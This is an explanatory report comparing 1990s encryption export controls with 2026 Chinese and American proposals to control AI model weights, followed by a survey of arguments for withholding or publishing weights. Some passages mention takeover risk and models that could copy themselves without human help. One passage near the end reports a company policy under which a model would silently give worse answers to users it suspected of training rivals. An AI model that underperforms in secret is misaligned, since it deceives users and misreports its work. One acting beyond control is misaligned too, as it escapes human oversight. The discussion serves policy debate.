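Clinton explained the order in an accompanying memorandum (White House, 1996). He wrote that encryption used abroad could harm national security and foreign policy, and that "international criminal organizations" could use it to threaten Americans' safety. He also acknowledged that people increasingly used encryption to protect their legitimate privacy and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy.

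"National security" included the NSA's interception of foreign messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent study requested by Congress, stated this much more plainly. It described export controls as a conflict between signals intelligence (the interception of communications) and the security needs of legitimate American businesses. Its preface acknowledged that widespread cryptography would damage intelligence gathering.

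The National Research Council also discussed police access and signals intelligence separately. Police need a court order or a warrant to read a suspect's messages. An agency that intercepts foreign communications is often interested in ministries, armies and companies that have committed no crime.

The controls suited intelligence agencies better than police. The administration did not seek to restrict encryption within the United States, according to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary of official policy in the Council's report. A drug dealer in Chicago could buy a strong encryption product in a shop, but its American maker could not legally sell it to a law firm in Frankfurt. A careful terrorist abroad could download PGP, so the controls worked best against people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Those people included many whom an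 intelligence agency might want to overhear, so the controls could still preserve much of the NSA's access.

The argument about crime was more than a pretext, because export limits did help the police. Software companies prefer to sell one version everywhere, so the limits also slowed the spread of strong encryption at home.

Officials admitted the intelligence interest but made it hard to check how much the controls still served it. Clinton declared in the order that exports could harm national security even when comparable foreign products existed, and that courts and the public could not examine the facts about those products without exposing classified information. The White House let the Commerce Secretary consider such products but did not require the Secretary to grant a licence because of them.

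### Why the controls gave way

Foreign encryption products did the most to undermine the controls. A researcher in any country could write an encryption program from a published description of a cipher. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Whenever a foreign customer bought one of the stronger products, an American company lost a sale without any benefit to the NSA.

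American companies therefore had a strong reason to lobby. Their public argument was also getting stronger, since online shops and banks needed secure connections with customers abroad. The National Research Council recommended that policy promote the widespread use of cryptography. It called for looser export controls, but not for their abolition. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* called the conclusion surprising, presumably because a panel appointed at Congress's request had told the government that its use of arms control law was inadequate for an information society.

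The courts added pressure but did not end the controls by themselves. Bernstein never obtained a final ruling from the appeals court, and another judge had rejected a similar challenge by the engineer Philip Karn in 1996. The government had let Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code, a distinction that was hard to defend once people could scan the book.

Export controls on encryption software were hard to enforce because the software was easy to copy. One person with a modem could send a small program abroad, and prosecutors then had to decide whether to treat a programmer as an arms dealer. They investigated Zimmermann for about three years, during which PGP kept spreading.

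The NSA kept some access after the controls ended because it could still exploit software flaws and break into the computers at either end of a conversation. Governments may find it easier to give up a control when they have other ways to keep the advantage it gives them.

### What the weak ciphers cost later

Browsers and servers had to work with export versions, so engineers built the weak options into shared protocols, and many left them there after 2000. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these options. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's request so that the site offered a 512-bit RSA export key, which was weak because RSA needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers do. Many browsers accepted the key because of a bug, and the attacker could then break it with about $100 of rented computing. At first, more than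 a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's own.

Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a related attack that worked on about 8% of the million most popular websites, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Export rules meant to weaken foreigners' security were still putting Americans at risk 15 years after the rules ended.

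This harm would not happen in the same way with AI models, because a new model doesn't have to stay compatible with an old one. A weakened model could still do lasting damage if foreign hospitals relied on it to find flaws in their software and it missed them.

### What China proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the list of exports that are banned or require a licence. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson named misuse as the danger in answers printed in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The spokesperson said that AI that writes and alters malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and could threaten everyone's security if non-state groups obtained it.

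Some of the proposed entries fit this reason. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of certain AI tools for generating malicious code and require a licence for tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The entry for large models is different. It covers the weights, source code and architecture of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

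- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

A model could meet any of these conditions without being much use to an attacker. The ranking condition has the least to do with misuse. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls, training efficiency and safety (ChinaTalk, 2026), so a model could need a licence because it was unusually popular or safe. The draft does not name a body to do the ranking.

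By 20 October, no released Chinese model appeared to have reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. But ChinaTalk counts four that exceed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. The two conditions give such different results because Chinese developers are short of chips and often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is

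6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

That is less than a tenth of the computing condition, yet the model would need a licence because of its size. A developer could avoid the size condition by building a model with just under two trillion parameters, though the model might still rank in the top ten. Most large developers will probably meet one of the conditions soon. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

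ChinaTalk classifies the controls on large models mainly as intellectual property protection, but notes that Xi Jinping has described such protection as a matter of national security. The new registration duty also covers Chinese technology that comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta before Beijing had the deal reversed. Preventing such a sale keeps a valuable company in Chinese hands but has little to do with stopping criminals.

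*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, is more candid than the ministry. It calls the listed technologies strategic assets and says China has gained bargaining chips to set against American controls on semiconductors. This is a commentator's opinion, and the ministry insists that the rules aren't aimed at any country. But the ministry also promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That promise makes sense as a way to protect a lead, but is less suited to preventing misuse, because a model can still be dangerous after a better one exists elsewhere.

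More charitably, the Chinese drafters may have chosen figures for size and computing power because they are easy to check and are rough signs of general ability, which tends to bring hacking ability with it. California's safety law also uses 10^26 operations to decide which models it covers. But the ranking condition is hard to explain this way, especially the parts about popularity and safety.

### Why publishing gets the lightest treatment

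An attacker can do more with published weights than with access to a hosted model, so a government worried mainly about misuse would be strictest about publication. China's draft is less strict about publication than about some private sales.

| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| From weights already public | Outside the controls |
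| From new weights that the developer publishes | Licence required, but automatic in principle |
| Through the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required, but can be automatic |
| From weights running on another company's servers abroad | Licence required |

The automatic licences would apply only to technologies on the restricted list. A tool covered by the ban on generating malicious code would not qualify, even if its developer wanted to publish it.

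The ministry says that developers could in effect export open-source technology as soon as they report it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it unclear what this would mean in practice. Colville also thinks the new duties could delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the most capable Chinese models. That would resemble the 40-bit limit, because determined users could still get strong models while many ordinary customers used whatever their cloud provider offered.

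Beijing has good reasons to keep publication easy, because published models win foreign users and make China's developers look generous. In *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, celebrates more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models and presents them as a cheap way for developing countries to obtain advanced AI. An automatic licence keeps publication easy while giving officials notice of each release. It also lets them delay or refuse licences later without building a new system.

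China does not appear to have adopted the rules by early December. The consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warned companies that the licensing duties and the special treatment of open source were still proposals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

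One part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand, including exports they had begun but not finished. According to a state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and People's Daily called it the world's largest open model. Registration has evidently not stopped publication. The draft may even have temporarily encouraged it, since companies can escape the final rules, as ChinaTalk points out, by publishing large models before those rules take effect.

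### American controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and also limited exports of advanced chips. Officials warned that hostile states could use such models for weapons and cyberattacks. They also openly sought an advantage, and the White House said that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

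The rule did not restrict the publication of weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because requiring a licence would achieve little if a foreign government could download something better. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt, so the rule was better suited to protecting a relative lead than to keeping dangerous abilities scarce.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on American business and to the treatment of dozens of friendly countries as less trusted partners. The rule would have had a limited direct effect on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since they sell access to their models and rarely share the weights. They would still have needed to consider it when putting models in foreign data centres.

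The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went further by covering people who used the models without receiving the weights. The Commerce Department required a licence for access by any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order lasted less than a month, and a 6 July bulletin from a Shenzhen city trade office lists its withdrawal (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026). China's ministry has taken the opposite position, that letting foreigners use a model through an API is not an export of the model's technology.

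### How well the comparison holds

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can hide messages behind a cipher, but can't use it to search a hospital's software for flaws and break in. An AI model can help with attacks as well as defence, so governments have a stronger case for controlling weights to prevent misuse than they had for controlling encryption. The case is weaker for a model that is good at accounting and poor at hacking, although China's draft could cover both kinds of model.

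The cost of making a frontier model also makes controls easier to enforce. In the 1990s, a good programmer could write a strong encryption program at home, whereas only a few companies can train a model near the frontier. A government could not watch everyone who might have written another PGP, but it can watch a few companies, which have staff and data centres to lose if they break the law.

This helps only until someone publishes the weights. Kimi K3 is a far larger file than PGP was, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer all 1,400 compressed gigabytes in a little over three hours. Running the model is much harder, so controlling chips may work better than controlling weights. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, a new American rule requires suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent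 large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. In the 1990s, controlling hardware would have done little to restrict encryption, because an ordinary home computer could run PGP.

Models also become outdated much faster than strong ciphers. A strong cipher from the 1990s can still protect messages today, so later controls could take little away from foreigners who already had one. A model published in 2025 is already far behind. A government that has allowed many releases may therefore still preserve an advantage by controlling the next model.

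American courts may be less of an obstacle to controls on weights than they were to controls on cryptography. Bernstein's case was about source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Nobody reads the trillions of numbers in a model's weights that way, although a developer could argue that publishing them for research is still speech. Commercial opposition is also likely to be weaker. Netscape and its competitors wanted to export the product the government was restricting, while the leading American AI companies make their money from hosted models and could gain if foreign customers lost free alternatives. Chinese developers, Nvidia and the companies that build on open models have more reason to resist.

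Foreign substitutes weaken controls, as they did in the 1990s, but they are now a bigger problem for the United States than for China. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights, users abroad would lose little, because the best open models are Chinese. If China did the same, users elsewhere would eventually have to rely on models like Amazon's Ergo, which at its release was 111 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If time horizons double every four months, that extra lag would nearly double the ratio of the best closed model's time horizon to the best open model's. American and European developers might then publish stronger models to win the users that Chinese companies had given up.

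## Arguments for withholding or publishing weights on grounds of power

Officials in Washington and Beijing have mostly defended controls on weights by citing the risk of attacks, even where the controls also protected a national lead. They could argue from power alone that a model is too dangerous to release if it would let its holder dominate everyone else. But such a model might be most dangerous when only one company or government has it, which would be a reason to publish the weights.

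### The case for withholding

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how one state could dominate the rest through AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. The state that owned them could use the resulting AI to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines, or to build a missile defence that leaves its rivals unable to strike back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this a "strategic monopoly" on power.

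This danger is a reason to withhold weights only if publishing them would help someone bring it about. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that anyone with the skill and the chips can retrain a published model without oversight. The possible misuses they list include governments' surveillance and control of their own populations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected open development to let more actors run AI close to the state of the art, since they would differ only in their chips and data.

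This step is weak for hostile states near the frontier of AI development, which gain little from a published model that is worse than their own. In 2026 the best published models were Chinese, so withholding them would not have kept them from the Chinese government. The step is stronger for a state or faction that has money and chips but no AI industry, because it would otherwise have to buy or steal a model.

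The case also requires that control by fewer holders be safer, and Bostrom gives the best reasons to think it is. Suppose a developer needs six more months to make a finished AI controllable. If rivals are close behind, taking that time loses the developer its lead, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without the safety work. In 2026, published models were close enough behind that if the leader paused for six months, a model about as good as its own could appear on Hugging Face before it resumed. But most of its closed competitors were even closer, so withholding weights would not have let it pause without losing its lead.

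Bostrom's other reason is that attack may prove cheaper than defence. If anyone can engineer an organism that wrecks the environment, and nobody can afford protection against it, one of many independent actors will eventually release it. A "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could prevent this.

A singleton could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship, and Bostrom treats the chance of a singleton separately from the chance that a small group captures the future. He thinks openness lowers both. Making capture by a small group less likely is attractive, but making a singleton less likely might be catastrophic. Considering only the risk of permanent catastrophe, he tentatively judges openness's overall effect on who holds power to be negative.

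He is therefore the only one of these writers who bases his argument against openness on the distribution of power itself, and he wants global coordination, which a company does not provide by keeping its model secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a single government project that seeks a strategic monopoly, because rivals might feel threatened and sabotage its data centres before it succeeded.

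### Misuse and loss of control in the same arguments

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss dominant states, but they base their case for restricting access to some AI on the threat from terrorists. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The capabilities they would restrict include help with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. This rule is hard to apply to automated AI research, because whether it favours attackers or defenders depends on what someone decides to research.

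Seger and colleagues also rest their case for withholding mainly on weapons and cyberattacks. Concentrated power comes up chiefly among the benefits of publishing, where they separate four things that people call democratising AI:

- Development: more people can study and modify models. Publishing helps most here.
- Use: people can adapt models to their own needs, though most also require a simple interface.
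- Profits: the developer captures less of the money, but rivals without chips can put only limited pressure on it.
- Governance: the public gets a say in what companies build and how. Publishing helps least here.

They add that publishing weights can strengthen the company that does it, because the company can easily add outsiders' improvements to its own products and recruit the people who made them, who are already trained.

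In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons was probably worth it. He guessed that this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still favored publication because outside researchers can retrain an open model and study its internals, which helps them learn to control later systems, and because the public gets a better idea of what AI can do.

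Greenblatt's conclusion depends on how large he thinks the later danger is. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity. On those figures, a year of publication would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered expected deaths from 20% to 19.999%. A change that small is impossible to measure, and publication could just as easily raise the figure. Greenblatt called the benefit uncertain and declined to campaign for such releases, but he also advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against them.

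His view changes at higher levels of capability. He thinks publication will probably be bad once models make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less sure about models that greatly accelerate research on biological weapons, but expects publishing those to be harmful too. Speeding up algorithmic progress is a capability that confers power, but his main worry is loss of control. He mentions coups only in passing, as a point in favour of publishing, because greater public awareness would reduce the risk.

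### The case for publishing

People have argued for openness out of fear of concentrated power since at least 2015, when Elon Musk explained OpenAI's founding by saying that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower" (quoted by Bostrom). Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, called the fear justified but reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small firms and public agencies have to automate their work with tools they can only rent from a few companies.

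One argument for publishing weights is that a developer's lead shrinks once others have the same model. On this view, a power threshold should work the opposite way from a misuse threshold, and the developer should publish a model because it confers power. The argument is strongest for models that are good at research and bad at attacks. It applies much less to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which may be dangerous both for the power it confers and for the attacks it enables.

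How far publishing spreads power depends on what is scarce. Bostrom considered a world where computing power is plentiful and one last idea leads to an AI far better than any before it. If every group works in secret, large groups have a disproportionate advantage. For example, if a group's chance of finding the idea grows with the square of its size, a team of 10 competing with a team of 100 has a chance of about 1%. If everyone shares earlier discoveries and the chance is simply proportional to size, the team of 10 has a chance of about 9%. Openness would then make a tiny group more likely to gain control of the future, which is the opposite of what supporters of openness want.

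If chips are scarce, openness shifts influence towards the large companies and rich governments that can afford them. That looks closer to the situation in 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that critics then expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. He writes that people can now use an open model but can't improve on it. This will be less true of models that can do AI research, though their users will still need chips for experiments.

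Holders of the same published model are also less independent than they look. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same template may share the same flaw. If fifty governments run Kimi K3 as a counterweight to an American company, a single hidden weakness could disable every copy at once. Several different open models would protect them better, so it matters that more than one developer keeps publishing.

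### The dispute of July and August 2026

Kimi K3 set off the year's main public argument about open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models by distillation. In response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter on 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. Microsoft's published copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now has more than 250 signatories.

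The signatories' arguments about power mostly concern the power of suppliers over customers. They write that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that organisations with their own copy of a model can't get locked into one provider. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They don't discuss coups, military dominance or automated research. They acknowledge that publishing weights carries risks, but want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared datasets and computing power.

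The signatories also want to extend American leadership, which is in tension with wanting to spread power. Many of them have a commercial interest too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can earn money from a model that someone else gives away.

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on 27 July. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression of its own people. But he says that whether such models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this danger, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only the Chinese army and security ministry can use. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stopping large-scale distillation.

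Open weights matter more to his secondary concern, which combines misuse with AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He would instead require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks China might agree to something similar for biological weapons. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

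Amodei's point about secrecy is convincing for China's own models but not for American ones. If distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, as he says, downloading an American company's best weights would help them even more. His reply also doesn't address the power of American AI companies and the American government. The tests he proposes would not measure this power, so a model could pass all of them and still give its owner a decisive advantage.

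In an assessment published in August, Alexander says he thinks open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", but he takes the risk of misuse just as seriously. He nevertheless opposes spending political effort on a ban now, because he thinks governments neglect threats until the first disaster and then overreact. AI would make a biological attack twice as effective before it made one a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to come first and frighten governments into banning open weights. He worries less about AI takeover, because closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and, if they are under control, could help people prepare.

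Alexander raises the best objection to his own argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one while models are only slightly helpful. He expects hacking to alarm governments soon enough anyway. If he is right, when publication stops will depend on when a criminal or terrorist first succeeds, and no government will have considered whether the public already has models strong enough to limit the leading companies' power.

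### A threshold on automated research

A government could turn Greenblatt's view into a rule and forbid the publication of any model that makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Testers would have to compare research with and without the model, which is difficult even for people inside the company. METR's central estimate, which is uncertain, would put Anthropic just past that level by August 2026. The result would also depend on who used the model, since the same weights might speed up research by half at a laboratory with 100,000 chips and hardly at all in a university department.

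Currently, each developer would decide for itself whether its model had reached the threshold. A leading company that keeps its models closed could support this rule without losing anything, because it would reach the threshold first and keep using its model, while competitors that depend on publishing weights would have to stop publishing them. Greenblatt expected large companies and governments to end the publication of weights around this level even without a campaign, and a company with a lead would have both a commercial and a safety reason to do so.

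The rule would protect the developer's lead less if the same threshold also limited what the developer could do with the model. A company barred from publishing a model could have to report the speed-up, admit inspectors, and give competitors or universities supervised access to the model.

### Publication after a fixed delay

Seger and colleagues argue that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", because society may become better able to withstand them. A simple version of this idea is a fixed delay, in which a regulator could require every developer that sells a model to publish its weights six months later. The rule would depend only on dates, not on test scores that companies could dispute.

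Much would depend on when the delay starts. Suppose a company uses a model privately for two months before selling it, and a six-month delay starts at the sale. Outsiders then get the model eight months after the company did. If time horizons double every four months, the company's own models can by then do tasks four times as long. If the company extends the private period to eight months, outsiders wait 14 months and the ratio rises to about 11, even though the company has complied with the rule. Starting the delay at the first internal use would prevent this, but only if an inspector could find out when that was.

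A fixed delay also does not limit how dangerous a published model may be, and six months would give little protection against a new pathogen. The regulator could exempt models that exceed a biological threshold from publication, but a company that wanted to keep its lead would then have a reason to interpret the threshold broadly enough to cover its own model.

A developer that voluntarily delays publishing its weights could later decide not to publish them. Bostrom observed that a developer could be open early on and go closed when it mattered, but that openness it can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI." A promise to publish next year is least reliable if next year's model turns out to be decisive. The developer could make the promise firmer by depositing the weights with an independent trustee who must publish them on a set date. But this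 would create another copy that thieves could steal, and the trustee could not easily refuse a government order to wait.

### Publication once rivals have caught up

Companies already follow something close to this third rule. AI Frontiers describes an unspoken consensus among American developers to publish models behind the frontier and keep those at the frontier closed, and gives gpt-oss as its example. Under a formal version, an evaluator such as CAISI or Epoch AI would compare models on agreed tests, and a company would have to publish its model once a competitor's matched it.

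This rule favours the leader more than the other two do. If the leader's best model scores 150 and the runner-up's scores 140, the runner-up must publish its best model and give up most of the income from it, because the leader has already passed 140. The leader must also publish its old 140-point model, but it can still sell the better one and study everything its competitor has released. It has to share the 150-point model only when another company reaches 150, and by then the model no longer gives it an advantage.

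Changing the comparison doesn't fix this, because if a company only has to publish after someone else has published an equally good model, every company can wait for another to go first. Under either version of the rule, a leading company could also keep its strongest model private and let the evaluator compare an older one.

The rule makes more sense for misuse, as long as the matching model is already public.

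### Whether a company should decide who holds power

Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks, one of the companies that signed the July letter. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people build weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work with the best models. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Konwinski objects that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make." Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

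This is a strong reply to a company that withholds a model because it would confer too much power, since the company keeps that power by keeping the weights. Its leaders may be careful people, as Konwinski grants, but users can't vote on who leads it next or whether a government takes it over. The argument for withholding a model to prevent misuse has less of this problem, because a company that denies terrorists a weapon doesn't normally plan to use the weapon itself.

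The reply also applies to a company that publishes weights. Seger and colleagues call open-sourcing a consequential decision and say private laboratories should probably share influence over it. Greenblatt thinks that publishing a model which may help amateurs make biological weapons would be a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. A chief executive who posts such weights online exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to. Still, a developer that publishes a model gives up control over it, while one that withholds the weights can keep deciding who gets access and on what terms.

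Seger and colleagues suggest several ways to move the decision out of the company. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to represent the population, could decide difficult questions about access. A trust run by such a group could hold a "golden share" that outvotes all other shareholders. Governments could require authorisation before release. Required authorisation is the easiest of these to enforce, but it gives the decision to a government that may want the model for itself, as intelligence agencies wanted Mythos Preview.

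Konwinski would rather build a publicly supported research commons with its own chips and access to the best models. Unlike publishing weights, this would help with the shortage of computing power, though he concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. An assembly seems better suited to setting a general rule, such as the length of a delay, than to judging each new model within days. In either role, its members would know only what the developer told them unless they had their own testers with access to each model before the company began using it.
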